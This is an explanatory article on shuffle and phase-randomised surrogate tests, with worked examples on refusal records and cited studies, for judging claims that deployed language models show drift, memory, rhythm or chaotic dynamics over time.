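# Shuffled and phase-randomised controls for claims that a deployed AI model's behaviour has structure in time

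## What does it mean to say that a deployed model's behaviour has structure in time?

Surrogate-data testing is a statistical method for deciding whether a recorded series has structure in time that a simple random process would not produce. An analyst computes the same number for the recorded series and for many randomised copies of it, then checks whether the recording's value stands out. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues set out the method in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (1992) to avoid claims of chaos where something simpler, such as linearly correlated noise, could explain the data. Researchers now make comparable claims about large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They have reported daily rhythms, memory, bursts and chaotic dynamics, including in models that companies have deployed for outside users.

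### Two records with the same refusal rate

Suppose a model receives sixteen borderline requests one after another and refuses half of them. With R for a refusal and A for an answer, the record might be RRRARAAARRAARAAR or RRRRAAAARRRRAAAA. The refusal rate is 50 per cent in both cases. But the second record alternates in blocks of four, so someone who has seen the earlier blocks can usually guess the next entry, which they couldn't do with the irregular record.

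Each record is a behaviour stream, a time-ordered list of what a model did. The entries here are whether the model refused, but they could also be scores, tokens, the times of actions or the model's internal states. The marginal distribution of a stream is how often each value occurs in it, ignoring order. For a yes/no stream, this is a single number, the marginal rate, which is the same for both records. The records differ in serial dependence, which is any dependence of a value on earlier values in the same stream.

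A stream is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over the period under analysis. Schreiber, in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, gives the usual textbook definition, that all conditional probabilities are constant in time. This definition applies to the unobserved process behind the data, and specialists have not agreed on one for a finite recording. Schreiber's working rule is that the recording should be long compared with the time scales of the system. A resting person's heartbeat often looks homogeneous over several minutes. A 24-hour recording is more problematic than a shorter or longer one because it covers a single cycle of the body clock. The same limit applies to audits of language models. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for asking a model the same brand-recommendation question many times, reports support for stationarity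 only within a 36-minute run.

The block record could have come from a model that tends to repeat its last decision under rules that never change, in which case the stream would be stationary with strong serial dependence. It could also have come from a model with no memory, if the provider switched a safety filter on and off every four requests. Sixteen entries are too few to tell which happened.

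### Autocorrelation and the power spectrum

To measure serial dependence, count each refusal as +1 and each answer as −1, so that both records have mean zero and variance one. The autocorrelation at lag τ is the average product of entries that stand τ places apart:

$$C(\tau)=\frac{x_1x_{1+\tau}+x_2x_{2+\tau}+\dots+x_{N-\tau}x_N}{N-\tau}$$

Here N is the length of the record and x_t is its t-th entry. At lag 1 the block record has fifteen neighbouring pairs, of which twelve agree and three differ, so C(1) = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. At lag 4 every pair differs, so C(4) = −1, and at lag 8 every pair agrees, so C(8) = 1. In the irregular record seven neighbouring pairs agree and eight differ, so C(1) is −0.07. Its value at lag 8 is 0.5, but only eight pairs remain at that distance, and so few pairs can give a large value by chance.

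The power spectrum describes the same dependence by frequency. Any finite record is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum gives the share of the record's variance that each frequency holds. The simplest estimate, the periodogram, comes from the Fourier transform of the data:

$$P(k)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{N}x_t\cos\frac{2\pi kt}{N}\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{N}x_t\sin\frac{2\pi kt}{N}\Big)^2\right]$$

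where k counts the cycles that fit into the record. The two sums measure how closely the record follows a cosine and a sine wave of that frequency. For the block record, 85 per cent of the variance sits at a period of eight requests. The other 15 per cent sits at a period of 2.7 requests, a faster wave that the sharp edges of the blocks require. The irregular record spreads its variance over all the available frequencies, and its largest share, at a period of four requests, is 31 per cent.

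The two descriptions are equivalent because, by the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, the power spectrum of a stationary process is the Fourier transform of its autocovariance, which is the autocorrelation before division by the variance. Both capture only linear dependence, which is measured by averaging products of two values at a time. A sharp peak in the spectrum indicates an oscillation. Power spread over a broad band is harder to interpret because, as Schreiber points out, either random noise or a deterministic irregular process can produce it.

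### Four kinds of stream

Whether an autocorrelation is surprising or expected depends on what allows one entry in the stream to influence the next.

**Independent calls over calendar time.** A researcher repeatedly sends a model the same request for hours or weeks, each time with a fresh context (the text a model reads before it produces its next output). Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, collected such a stream from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most research of this type assumes that if the model snapshot, settings and prompt are fixed, average performance does not depend on when the request is sent. Tschisgale and Wulff call this assumption "time invariance". Because each context is fresh, an earlier answer cannot affect a later one through the text. If the order of the scores still matters, something around the model must have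 changed, for example through an unannounced update or a change in the servers or the software that runs it.

Changes in the outside world can also affect a deployed model's behaviour. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several chatbots in the weeks before the US midterm elections and lists web search among the possible causes of drift, along with routing and model updates. For four of the chatbot settings, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which those settings differed from other models on the same day. Some of the difference over 25 days is ordinary scatter, because the measure compares individual responses, which can differ even on the same day.

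**Turns or tokens inside one context.** Here the model reads its own earlier output before writing more, so some dependence comes with the design. How much of it a researcher sees depends heavily on what they measure. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, computed 66 turn-by-turn metrics on 202 conversations between people and models. The average lag-1 autocorrelation ran from −0.393 for a metric built from differences to 0.922 for a running total. A running total carries every earlier turn forward by construction, so a high value there says little about the model. (The corpus is also narrow: one of its four users supplied 79.1 per cent of the turn pairs.)

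At the level of single tokens, the dependence can be weak. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) examined the entropy of each token, or how unsure the model was about what to write next, in 18,705 generated sequences. The median lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.061. About a fifth of the sequences fell outside the band that should hold 95 per cent of purely random ones, so the dependence is real in part of the sample, though mild in most of it.

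**The times at which agents act.** An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act without waiting for a user's message, and the stream is the series of times at which it acts. A timer often sets these times. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the timer woke each agent every 20 minutes in the experiment reported in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), whereas *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes a usual cycle of four hours or more. A regular rhythm in such a stream may come entirely from the timer.

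**Internal states.** As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token position. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) defines a layer's autocorrelation as the average dot product between its activations at two positions a given lag apart. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, this autocorrelation decays more slowly in deeper layers. "Time" here means position in the text. The text came from an existing collection, so part of the persistence comes from the text itself, since a paragraph usually stays on one topic. Cagnetta and Acevedo use this in their explanation of the slower decay, which is that deeper layers encode more abstract properties of the text, and these last longer.

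### Four kinds of claim

Statements about structure in time also differ in what they assert, and authors often slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that *the rate changes with time*. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, kept question difficulty constant through 100-turn dialogues and found that accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within the first twenty turns. A claim of this type needs a baseline for how much a model varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured such a baseline when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, and found that a single version gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked the same thing again.

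A second claim is that *outputs are linearly correlated*, so that a high value tends to follow another high value (positive correlation) or a low one (negative correlation). Schessl found positive correlation in three series of labels that mark manipulative behaviour turn by turn, with median lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.35, 0.31 and 0.16.

*The process is periodic* is a stronger claim, because it requires the pattern to repeat at a fixed interval. Tschisgale and Wulff make this claim for GPT-4o, attributing about 20 per cent of the variance in its average scores to daily and weekly rhythms.

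The strongest claim is that *the process is nonlinear*, or more specifically chaotic. A linear Gaussian process computes each value as a weighted sum of past values plus bell-curve noise. A process has nonlinear dynamics if it depends on its past in a way that no linear Gaussian process can reproduce, even after a fixed monotone rescaling of its values. Chaos is the special case in which the gap between two nearly identical states grows exponentially, roughly as e^(λn) over n steps, where λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. At λ = 0.1 the gap doubles about every seven steps. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) calls behaviour chaotic when this exponent is positive and no period is found. It studies a system that feeds an averaged token representation back into the model at each step. Ordinary text generation feeds back one chosen token, so the finding does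 not transfer directly to a chatbot.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A model with no memory might refuse 20 per cent of requests in the first half of a long record and 80 per cent in the second. The overall refusal rate is then 50 per cent and the variance is 0.25. Two neighbouring entries nearly always fall in the same half, where the rate is 0.3 away from the overall mean, so their covariance is about 0.3² = 0.09. The autocorrelation at short lags is therefore about 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, close to what Schessl measured for the most persistent of the labels, and all of it comes from one change of rate. Periodicity also produces correlation, but so do blocks of refusals with irregular lengths, which have no period.

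A language model is a nonlinear function of its input, but that does not mean its outputs need nonlinear analysis. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, reject this inference for physical and biological systems. A system can contain nonlinear parts that leave no trace in the particular signal recorded, so evidence of nonlinearity has to come from the data.

### Comparing a record with randomised copies

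A test against randomised copies is an attempt to reject the null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the recording came from the kind of process the copies represent. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (Tan, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in six steps. The analyst states the null hypothesis, finds a way to generate data that agrees with it while keeping chosen features of the recording, and generates a set of these copies, called surrogates. The analyst then picks a test statistic and finds its distribution over the surrogates, computes the same statistic on the recording, and checks whether that value fits the distribution.

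The two refusal records are short enough to test exactly. The null hypothesis is that every entry is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the surrogates are reorderings of the sixteen entries, and the statistic is the lag-1 autocorrelation. Eight Rs and eight As have 12,870 distinct orders. Only 114 of them, or 0.9 per cent, have an autocorrelation at least as high as the block record's 0.6, while about 60 per cent have one at least as high as the irregular record's −0.07. The analyst therefore rejects the null hypothesis for the block record and has no reason to reject it for the irregular record.

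A longer stream has too many possible orders to list, so the analyst draws a sample of surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz explain that nineteen are enough for a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, because the recording then has a one-in-twenty chance of ranking highest if the null hypothesis is true.

The null hypothesis assumed both independence and a fixed distribution, so rejecting it doesn't show which assumption failed. The model that repeats its last decision and the filter that flips every four requests both lead to rejection.

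A failure to reject is even less informative, because either the null hypothesis holds or the statistic can't detect the structure in the data. For example, the record RRAARRAARRAARRAA is perfectly periodic, but eight of its neighbouring pairs agree and seven differ. Its lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore only 0.07, and 40 per cent of all reorderings have a value at least as high. At lag 2 every pair differs and the autocorrelation is −1.

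The claim a surrogate test can address depends on what the surrogates preserve. A shuffled copy keeps only the recording's marginal distribution, so any serial dependence can make the recording differ from it. Linearly correlated noise has such dependence, and Theiler and colleagues did not want people to mistake it for chaos. To argue for nonlinear dynamics, an analyst needs copies that keep the autocorrelation as well.

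## How does a shuffle test work, and what does it rule out?

A shuffle test is a surrogate test in which the copies are random reorderings of the recorded stream. Tan and colleagues make each copy by assigning a random number to each recorded value and sorting the values by those numbers, so each recorded value appears exactly once. The analyst makes M copies and counts those whose test statistic is at least as extreme as the recording's. This count gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

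The analyst has to choose the test statistic before looking at the order of the data. An analyst who plots refusals over time, notices a cluster at weekends and then tests for weekend clusters has used the result to choose the test. Schreiber and Schmitz allow the choice to be guided only by information that the data and the surrogates share. For a shuffle, this is the marginal distribution, so the analyst may look at the overall refusal rate but not at when the refusals happened.

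The null hypothesis of a shuffle test is that the values are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition, but so do some dependent streams. Suppose a provider randomly assigns each user a strict or a lenient version of a model for a whole session. Early refusals then predict later ones, because a user who gets them is more likely to have the strict version. But within the session, every order of the same refusals and answers was equally likely, so shuffling that session cannot reveal the dependence.

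### A worked example with ten outcomes

Suppose a model passes the first five of ten tests and fails the other five, which gives the record 1111100000. The test statistic is the number of runs, or unbroken stretches of the same outcome, and this record has two. Five 1s and five 0s can be ordered in 252 ways, with six runs on average, and only 1111100000 and 0000011111 have as few as two. If every order is equally likely, the probability of so few runs is 2/252, or about 0.008.

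With a random sample of shuffles instead of the full list, the p-value comes from a rank:

$$p=\frac{b+1}{M+1}$$

where b is the number of shuffled copies at least as extreme as the recording. Under the null hypothesis the recording is just one more random order, so it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top b + 1 places is (b + 1)/(M + 1). The extra 1 stands for the recording itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the same correction by adding the original order to the set of shuffles.

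With M surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), so a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs at least 19 surrogates. A two-sided test rejects if the recording ranks highest or lowest, which has a probability of 2/(M + 1) under the null hypothesis, so it needs at least 39.

These are minimums, and using more surrogates improves the chance of detecting real structure. In the example, each shuffle has a 1 in 126 chance of producing two runs. With 19 shuffles, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one does, which raises the p-value to 0.10 or more and hides the effect. With 999 shuffles, about eight will have two runs, and the p-value will be close to 0.009.

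Many programs calculate the p-value as b/M instead of (b + 1)/(M + 1), which makes it too small. With 20 surrogates and a 5 per cent threshold, b/M rejects a true null hypothesis 9.5 per cent of the time (2/21). It can also give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 tests would return zero even if no gene had any effect, and those zeros would survive every correction for multiple testing. Phipson and Smyth add that (b + 1)/(M + 1) is itself slightly too large when shuffles can repeat, though this matters only if few distinct orders exist.

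Some authors report how many standard deviations ("sigmas") separate the recording's statistic from the surrogates' average. Theiler and colleagues did so in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* to save computing time, but noted that ranks are more robust. Schreiber and Schmitz advise against sigmas because their use assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which many statistics do not have.

### Testing many lags or frequencies

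Someone looking for memory or rhythm rarely knows in advance which lag or frequency it will appear at. Testing 100 lags at the 5 per cent level produces about five false alarms on average when order carries no information. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 lags, each test would have to reach p = 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 surrogates. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap.

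A better remedy is to compare maximums. The analyst finds the largest autocorrelation, ignoring sign, across all 100 lags in the recording and in each shuffled copy, then ranks the recording's maximum among the copies' maximums. Each copy has the same 100 chances as the recording to produce a large value by accident, so 19 copies are again enough for a 5 per cent test.

Testing several lags together detects the pattern in the periodic record RRAARRAARRAARRAA, which a test at lag 1 alone missed. Over lags 1 to 4, the record's largest absolute autocorrelation is 1. Only 24 of the 12,870 possible orders reach that value at any of the four lags, so p is about 0.002.

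Using the maximum across lags can favour long lags, because they leave fewer pairs to average, so their autocorrelations vary more and tend to supply the largest value. In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), who work on brain imaging, require a pivotal statistic for corrections that use a maximum. The distribution of a pivotal statistic under the null hypothesis doesn't depend on unknown quantities such as the variance. Dividing each lag's autocorrelation by its standard deviation over the shuffles goes some way towards meeting this requirement.

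The same problem arises when an analyst tries several statistics, prompts or models and reports the one that stood out. Theiler and colleagues recommend counting all the tests and using a stricter significance threshold as the number grows.

### Shuffling answers, batches or conversations

Records of deployed models often have levels. Answers belong to conversations, or to batches that a script sends at the same hour. Which unit the analyst shuffles determines the null hypothesis. Suppose the record 1111100000 came from two conversations of five turns each:

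| Unit to shuffle | What the copies keep | Null hypothesis | p-value for two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, across the whole record | The overall pass rate | Order carries no information at any level | 0.008 |
| Answers within each conversation | Each conversation's own pass rate | Turn order within a conversation doesn't matter | 1 |
| Whole conversations | Everything inside each conversation | The order of the conversations doesn't matter | 1 |

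The first shuffle test rejects because one conversation went well and the other badly, perhaps because the second user asked harder questions. Within each conversation all the outcomes are the same, so reordering them changes nothing. Swapping the two conversations gives 0000011111, which also has two runs. After allowing for differences between conversations, the analyst has no evidence of structure in time.

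The technical terms for the second and third rows are within-block and whole-block exchangeability, which *Permutation inference for the general linear model* defines. Winkler and colleagues extend them to several levels, so an analyst can, for example, shuffle both answers within batches and batches within days. Shuffling within blocks of clock time to control for drift applies the same idea.

Small differences between batches are enough to make a free shuffle test reject. If 1,000 answers come in batches of ten, and differences between batches account for a tenth of the variance, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.09, because nine out of ten neighbouring pairs share a batch. In freely shuffled copies, it scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The test will therefore usually reject, even if the batches came in random order.

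Brookshire (2022), in *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure*, found this error in psychology, where researchers had reported that human attention switches between objects several times a second. In one set of simulations, Brookshire drew an independent random accuracy for each moment after a cue and applied it to all the trials at that moment. Two published procedures that shuffle single trials detected a "rhythm" in 21.9 and 47.0 per cent of these simulations, instead of the expected 5 per cent, because shuffling broke up the groups of trials that shared an accuracy. The rate was 3.8 per cent when Brookshire first averaged the trials at each moment and then built surrogates for the averages.

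Shuffling only whole conversations leaves fewer possible orders. Three conversations have only six, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6. Winkler and colleagues also allow two blocks to be swapped only if they have the same size and the same internal dependence. Real conversations differ in length, so an analyst would have to cut them to a common length or compare only conversations that match.

### Shuffled copies and fitted models

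An analyst can generate independent data by shuffling the recorded values, or by estimating their distribution and drawing new values from it. Theiler and Prichard, in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, call copies drawn from a fitted model typical realisations. Constrained realisations match the recording exactly on chosen properties and are otherwise random. To test for independence, an analyst makes a typical realisation by drawing from the recorded values with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. A shuffle is a constrained realisation because it uses each recorded value exactly once.

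The choice between shuffling and drawing with replacement matters when the statistic also depends on how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests and the statistic is the number of neighbouring pairs in which it refuses both. Copies drawn with replacement will mostly have between 40 and 60 refusals, which moves the expected number of double refusals from about 16 to 36. This variation is unrelated to order and can hide a real tendency for refusals to cluster. Shuffling removes it because every shuffled copy has exactly 50 refusals. In simulations with a similar statistic, Theiler and Prichard found that the test lost much of its power when they drew with replacement, but did as well as a test based on the ordinary autocorrelation when they shuffled.

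*Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (Moore and Altmann, 2026) gives three conditions for a constrained surrogate. The analyst must choose it at random, with equal probability, from a set of sequences that are all equally likely under the null hypothesis. The set must contain the recording. The analyst must also get the same set when starting from any sequence in it. Shuffling satisfies all three conditions for independent draws, because the probability of a list of such draws doesn't depend on their order.

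Moore and Altmann also describe two limits of shuffling. Shuffling only reorders the recorded values, so it can't estimate the probability of an event more extreme than any seen so far. It also makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it can't test such an assumption. This second limit affects claims about bursts. People often call an agent's activity bursty if the gaps between its actions vary more than they would in a memoryless process, where the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean. Shuffling the gaps changes neither the standard deviation nor the mean, so every shuffled copy ties with the recording and the p-value is 1.

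Their method avoids this problem by changing the values themselves. In a memoryless process, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, and the likelihood of a set of gaps depends only on their sum. The algorithm picks two gaps at random, splits their combined length between them at a random point, and repeats this many times. This changes the individual gaps but keeps their sum fixed. Other distributions need other constraints, such as a fixed product for a power law.

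Moore and Altmann applied the exponential version to the gaps between repetitions of a word in Charles Darwin's *The Voyage of the Beagle*. The word "strait" appeared in clusters, while "chapter" recurred more regularly than a memoryless process would allow. On simulated data, tests using their surrogates rejected true hypotheses at the intended rate of 10 per cent, whereas tests using fitted models rejected too few of them in short samples. Neither kind of test was always better at detecting false hypotheses. The method assumes the values are independent, and Moore and Altmann leave correlated data to future work.

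### What a rejection leaves open

A rejection shows that order matters, but it doesn't show whether the cause is drift, linear correlation, a rhythm or a nonlinear rule, because shuffling destroys all four. The ten outcomes 1111100000, for example, would fit any of them.

A rejection from a shuffle test based on lag-1 autocorrelation does not prove that neighbouring values are correlated. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, give an example in which each value is the product of two neighbouring random numbers from a longer independent series with mean zero. Consecutive values share a factor, so values of large magnitude tend to sit next to each other, but their signs are unrelated and the true autocorrelation is zero. If the underlying numbers follow a bell curve, Romano and Tirlea's formula gives a rejection rate of 26 per cent in long series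 for a nominal 5 per cent test. Cubing the underlying numbers first raises the rate to 77 per cent.

These rejections of exchangeability are correct, because the values do depend on each other, but they are misleading as evidence of correlation. In extreme cases, a series whose true autocorrelation is slightly negative has almost an even chance of producing a significant positive estimate.

Romano and Tirlea's remedy is to divide the sample autocorrelation, in the recording and in every shuffled copy, by an estimate of its standard error that allows for dependence. The test remains exact for independent data. It also has the right false-positive rate when the values are dependent but uncorrelated, provided the series is long and stationary and its dependence fades quickly enough. An analyst can then treat a rejection as evidence about the autocorrelation itself.

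Mistaking correlation over time for rhythm is probably the greater risk in studies of deployed models, because a peak in a spectrum looks so much like a cycle. Brookshire also simulated accuracy as a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus noise, so the series has memory but no period. The two shuffling procedures nevertheless produced false positives for rhythm in 22.6 and 73.8 per cent of these simulations, and in 46.0 and 83.5 per cent of simulated random walks.

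Surrogates from a fitted first-order autoregressive model brought the rates down to 2.7 and 4.4 per cent, because these surrogates also had short-term memory. Brookshire applied this test, and a second that allows for such memory, to published data on attention and found no evidence of a rhythm with either. The data could still contain one, since some real rhythms are too weak or too slow for either test to detect. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* has since reported both rhythmic and aperiodic structure across five experiments.

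## How does phase randomisation work, and what does it add?

Phase randomisation produces surrogates that keep the recording's autocorrelation, which shuffling destroys. The fitted surrogates in Brookshire's study were also autocorrelated, but only in the way a first-order model allows. Phase randomisation keeps the correlation at every lag, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a model. If a recording differs clearly from these surrogates, its linear correlations alone cannot explain the difference.

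### The FT surrogate

Each of the sine waves that make up a record has a height and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where it starts. The power spectrum depends only on the heights, so an analyst can change the phases without affecting it. The simplest version, the FT (Fourier transform) surrogate, takes four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the recording. The result is one complex number per frequency, whose size gives the wave's height and whose angle gives its phase.
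2. Keep all the sizes.
3. Replace each angle with a random one between 0 and 2π. The transform lists most frequencies twice, at positions k and N − k, and the second entry must get the negative of the first one's angle. Leave the mean (k = 0) alone and, if N is even, the entry at k = N/2, because these have no partner.
4. Invert the transform to get a new series.

Without the symmetry in step 3, the imaginary parts would not cancel and the result would not be a series of real numbers. This step is easy to get wrong. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* (Theiler, Linsay and Rubin, 1993) points out that an earlier published recipe for it was incorrect.

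In terms of waves, the surrogate is

$$\tilde{x}_t=\bar{x}+\sum_{k}a_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kt}{N}+\psi_k\right)$$

where x̄ is the recording's mean, a_k is the height of the wave with k cycles, and ψ_k is its random phase.

The block record RRRRAAAARRRRAAAA, coded as +1 and −1 as before, contains only two waves, a slower one of height 1.31 and a faster one of height 0.54. If both random phases are zero, the surrogate is 1.85, 0.54, 0, −0.54, −1.85, −0.54, 0, 0.54, followed by the same eight numbers. It has the same spectrum as the block record, but none of its values is +1 or −1, so none represents a refusal or an answer. This is why yes/no records need other methods.

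**Why the autocorrelation survives.** Over a complete record, the product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero. The product of a wave with a delayed copy of itself depends on the delay but not on where the wave started. The autocovariance is therefore

$$C_p(\tau)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}a_k^2\cos\frac{2\pi k\tau}{N}$$

which contains no phases. The subscript p stands for periodic, because this version joins the end of the record to its beginning. At lag 1 it is 0.5 for both the block record and its surrogate. The ordinary autocorrelation, which leaves out the pair that joins the two ends, is 0.6 for the record and 0.47 for the surrogate. The gap is large here because the record has only sixteen entries. At short lags in a long record it is usually negligible.

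**The surrogate's values tend to be roughly Gaussian.** Each value is a sum of many waves with independent random phases, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) prove this in *The Spectrum Is Not Enough*, on the condition that no single frequency keeps a fixed share of the variance as the record grows. A record with one very strong daily cycle would not meet this condition. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, shows how quickly the sum approaches a bell curve as waves are added. It is 0 for a bell curve, −1.5 for a single wave and −0.015 for a sum of 100 equally strong waves.

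The null hypothesis is that a stationary linear Gaussian process produced the recording. Such a process has the form

$$x_t=c+b_1x_{t-1}+b_2x_{t-2}+\dots+b_qx_{t-q}+\sigma e_t$$

where c, the b's and σ are constants and e_t is independent bell-curve noise. The mean and the autocovariance describe this process completely, so copies that share them with the recording, and are otherwise random, represent the null hypothesis. Stationarity is part of it. In simulations, *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* found that a violation of stationarity is often enough to cause a rejection.

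An analyst could instead fit the equation to the recording and run it with new noise. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* prefers the Fourier method because small errors in the fitted constants can make the simulated series grow without limit, particularly if the data are nearly periodic.

### Statistics that can detect a difference

A statistic that depends only on the power spectrum has the same value for the recording and for every FT surrogate, so it can never lead the analyst to reject the null hypothesis. The test needs a statistic that responds to some other property of the recording, and Schreiber and Schmitz recommend two.

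The first measures asymmetry in time, using the average of (x_t − x_{t−τ})³. A linear Gaussian process has the same statistics forwards and backwards, so this average should be close to zero. It would be far from zero for a score that climbs slowly and then collapses.

The second is a nonlinear prediction error. To forecast the next value, a program finds earlier stretches of the recording that resemble the latest one and averages the values that followed them. If the recording follows a nonlinear rule, these forecasts should be more accurate for the recording than for its surrogates. Schreiber and Schmitz found that simple prediction errors such as this worked best when a process showed little asymmetry in time.

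Cakiroglu and colleagues used a similar forecasting method on standard benchmarks. In a sample of electricity-use series, looking up similar stretches reduced the median squared error by 43 per cent compared with a linear forecast. On FT surrogates of the same series, the lookup increased the error by 32 per cent. The original series therefore contained patterns useful for forecasting that their power spectra did not capture.

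### AAFT: allowing for values that are not Gaussian

Few recordings have values that follow a bell curve. The time between an agent's actions can't be negative, for example, and test scores have a maximum. FT surrogates would differ from such recordings even if the underlying process were linear.

Schreiber and Schmitz simulated a series with sharp bursts that could be mistaken for groups of neurons firing together. They made it by cubing the values of a first-order autoregressive process, which enlarges big values much more than small ones and so turns ordinary fluctuations into bursts.

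*Testing for nonlinearity in time series* therefore proposes a wider null hypothesis, which is that the recording is s_t = h(x_t), where x_t comes from a stationary linear Gaussian process. The function h is a fixed monotone rescaling, so it preserves the order of the values and depends only on the current one. The amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (AAFT) makes surrogates for this hypothesis:

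1. Draw N Gaussian random numbers and arrange them in the same rank order as the recording, so that the largest number stands where the largest recorded value stood, and so on.
2. Make an FT surrogate of this Gaussian series.
3. Arrange the recorded values in the same rank order as the FT surrogate.

Step 1 is meant to undo the rescaling, and step 3 reapplies it. An AAFT surrogate contains each recorded value exactly once, so it is a shuffle of the data, but one that approximately keeps the linear correlations.

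The null hypothesis assumes that the measurement is fixed and depends only on the current value, and both assumptions limit what a rejection means. Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, point out that a measurement that combines values from several times falls outside the null hypothesis, even if the underlying process is linear. One of their examples is the change from one value to the next in a rescaled linear series. An analyst who tests turn-by-turn changes in a model's score could therefore get a rejection caused by taking differences.

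### False rejections with AAFT

AAFT surrogates tend to have too flat a spectrum. Schreiber and Schmitz showed this with 4,096 measurements of the breathing of a patient with sleep apnoea, taken every half second. The 19 AAFT surrogates they made had too low a main peak in the spectrum and too much power at low and high frequencies. This happens because step 1 has to estimate the inverse of h from a finite sample. The errors in that estimate are almost independent from one moment to the next, so they act like added white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies.

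Nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true for the breathing data, so they can't show how often the distortion causes false rejections. Schreiber and Schmitz therefore simulated a process for which it is true. Each value was 0.95 times the previous one plus noise, and they then applied a mild monotone rescaling. They ran 300 tests on series of 2,048 points, with 19 surrogates per test and a nonlinear prediction error as the statistic. The tests should have rejected the null hypothesis 5 per cent of the time but did so 66 per cent of the time. They call the example particularly dramatic because of its strong correlations. The bias is smaller in longer series.

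### IAAFT: correcting the spectrum repeatedly

Their solution was the iterative version, IAAFT, which alternates between correcting the spectrum and correcting the values:

1. Store the recorded values in sorted order, along with the sizes from the recording's Fourier transform.
2. Shuffle the recording at random.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the shuffled series, replace its sizes with the stored ones, keep its phases and invert.
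4. Replace the resulting numbers with the recorded values in the same rank order.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the order stops changing.

Step 3 restores the original spectrum exactly but changes the values. Step 4 restores the values but disturbs the spectrum again, usually less with each round. In the simulation above, the false-rejection rate fell to about 5 per cent after seven rounds.

The procedure normally stops before the values and the spectrum both match the recording's exactly. Schreiber and Schmitz expected an exact match of both only for trivial copies, such as the recording itself with its starting point moved. The analyst therefore chooses which one to match exactly, stopping after step 4 for the values or after step 3 for the spectrum. Schreiber and Schmitz consider exact values safer for coarsely rounded data, and an exact spectrum more suitable if linear correlations dominate.

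IAAFT is still in common use. *Possible fractal nature of accretion flows in MAD and SANE simulations* (2026), an astrophysics paper, uses it with 39 surrogates per series for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

### Kugiumtzis's tests of surrogate quality

Small errors in IAAFT surrogates can still cause false rejections. *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity* (Kugiumtzis, 1999) simulated a first-order autoregressive process and raised its values to powers from 1 to 10. Only the odd powers are monotone rescalings, because even powers give −2 and 2 the same value.

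AAFT surrogates had the right lag-1 autocorrelation for odd powers but one that was too low for even powers. IAAFT surrogates that matched the data's values exactly also had biased autocorrelations, and the bias was worse for odd powers. Kugiumtzis could not explain this, and series of 16,384 points showed the same bias. The autocorrelations also barely varied between these surrogates, so a small shared error looked highly significant and the tests rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

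The version with the exact spectrum removed the error in autocorrelation. But it gave too many rejections for the third and fifth powers when the statistic was a nonlinear forecast, perhaps because its values no longer exactly matched those of the data. Kugiumtzis still recommends this version in general, except where details of the distribution matter, such as important outliers.

On real data, the choice of surrogate could change the conclusion. For a recording of the brain's electrical activity, AAFT surrogates suggested nonlinearity. But Kugiumtzis found the same difference between the recording and the surrogates using purely linear forecasts, so it came from the surrogates' incorrect autocorrelation. With exact-spectrum IAAFT surrogates, neither linear nor nonlinear forecasts gave a significant result.

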